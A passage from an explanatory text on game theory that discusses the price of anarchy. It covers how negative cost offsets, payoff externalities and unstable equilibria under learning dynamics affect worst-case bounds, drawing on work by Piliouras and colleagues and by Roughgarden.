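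The ratio of 6 doesn't contradict the bound of 5/2, because the proof of that bound requires $\beta$ to be at least zero. The new cost is $x - 0.9$, where $x$ is the number of users, so $\beta$ is $-0.9$. Piliouras and colleagues argue that this condition excludes realistic cases. For example, a machine may need 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it must be reset between tasks. The time for $x$ tasks is then $2x-1$, which is positive whenever anyone uses the machine. Delay formulas fitted to data can also have negative terms. Piliouras and colleagues show that without the condition, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even for pure equilibria in games with two players and two actions each.

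Payoff changes that depend on the other players' actions can even alter which profile has the highest total. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and cooperating adds 2 to the other player's. The total is 4 if both cooperate and 2 in equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 2. If we remove the 2 that each player receives from the other's cooperation, defecting is still better by 1, but mutual defection now has the highest total and the price of anarchy is 1.

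This example also suggests the reply that a measure of total welfare should count the benefit to the other player, even though self-interested players ignore it. Measuring welfare therefore requires more information than predicting behaviour. The problem of the zero point is more serious when payoffs have no natural zero. A ratio of total travel times has a clear meaning, but a ratio of utilities may not. When it doesn't, the difference between the worst equilibrium and the optimum is easier to interpret, because adding a constant to every cost doesn't change it.

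### Worst equilibria that learners leave

Piliouras and colleagues also point out that learners may never reach the equilibria that make the bounds tight. In the example with four drivers, each driver is indifferent between the two routes when all take the detour. But if each driver takes the direct road with the same small probability $w$, that road takes $3w$ less time than the detour for the two drivers who start at U and $w$ less for the other two. Replicator learners who start this way all shift towards the direct road and end at the optimum, with a total of 4 instead of 10.

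They prove that the worst pure equilibria in this and another standard example are unstable. A small change in the costs can make such an equilibrium strict, but only a small region of starting points then leads to it. One could instead average the cost over equilibria, weighting each by the share of starting points that lead to it. In one of their families of games with an unbounded price of anarchy, this average is at most twice the optimum. But subtracting a constant from the costs can also make the ratio of this average to the optimum arbitrarily large.

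A bound for a whole class of games can also be very loose in a single game. For two drivers and two roads, the ratio of 5/2 allows a total cost of 5, but the total is only 4 even when the drivers always share a road. Play that satisfies such a bound may therefore leave every player worse off than they could guarantee alone.

The bounds also don't cover learners who react too strongly to have low regret. Piliouras and colleagues study very large populations in which delays grow like the $p$-th power of traffic. With large enough learning steps, the average delay can be $2^p$ times the optimum, the same ratio as when all the traffic takes one of two identical roads instead of splitting evenly.

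### What worst-case bounds are for

Roughgarden argues that worst-case bounds make it unnecessary to predict a single outcome. A bound of 5/2 applies to every network with linear delays that meets the conditions, whatever no-regret rules the drivers use and wherever they start, even if their play never settles. A planner who knows little about the drivers can use it to judge whether central control could save much. The guarantee still holds when the worst equilibrium is unstable, as it is here, but actual losses may be much smaller.

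A high price of anarchy is harder to interpret, because it may result from an equilibrium that learners would leave or from where zero is set on the payoff scale. For a game small enough to write down, the range of total payoffs across CCEs, computed by linear programming, is more informative.
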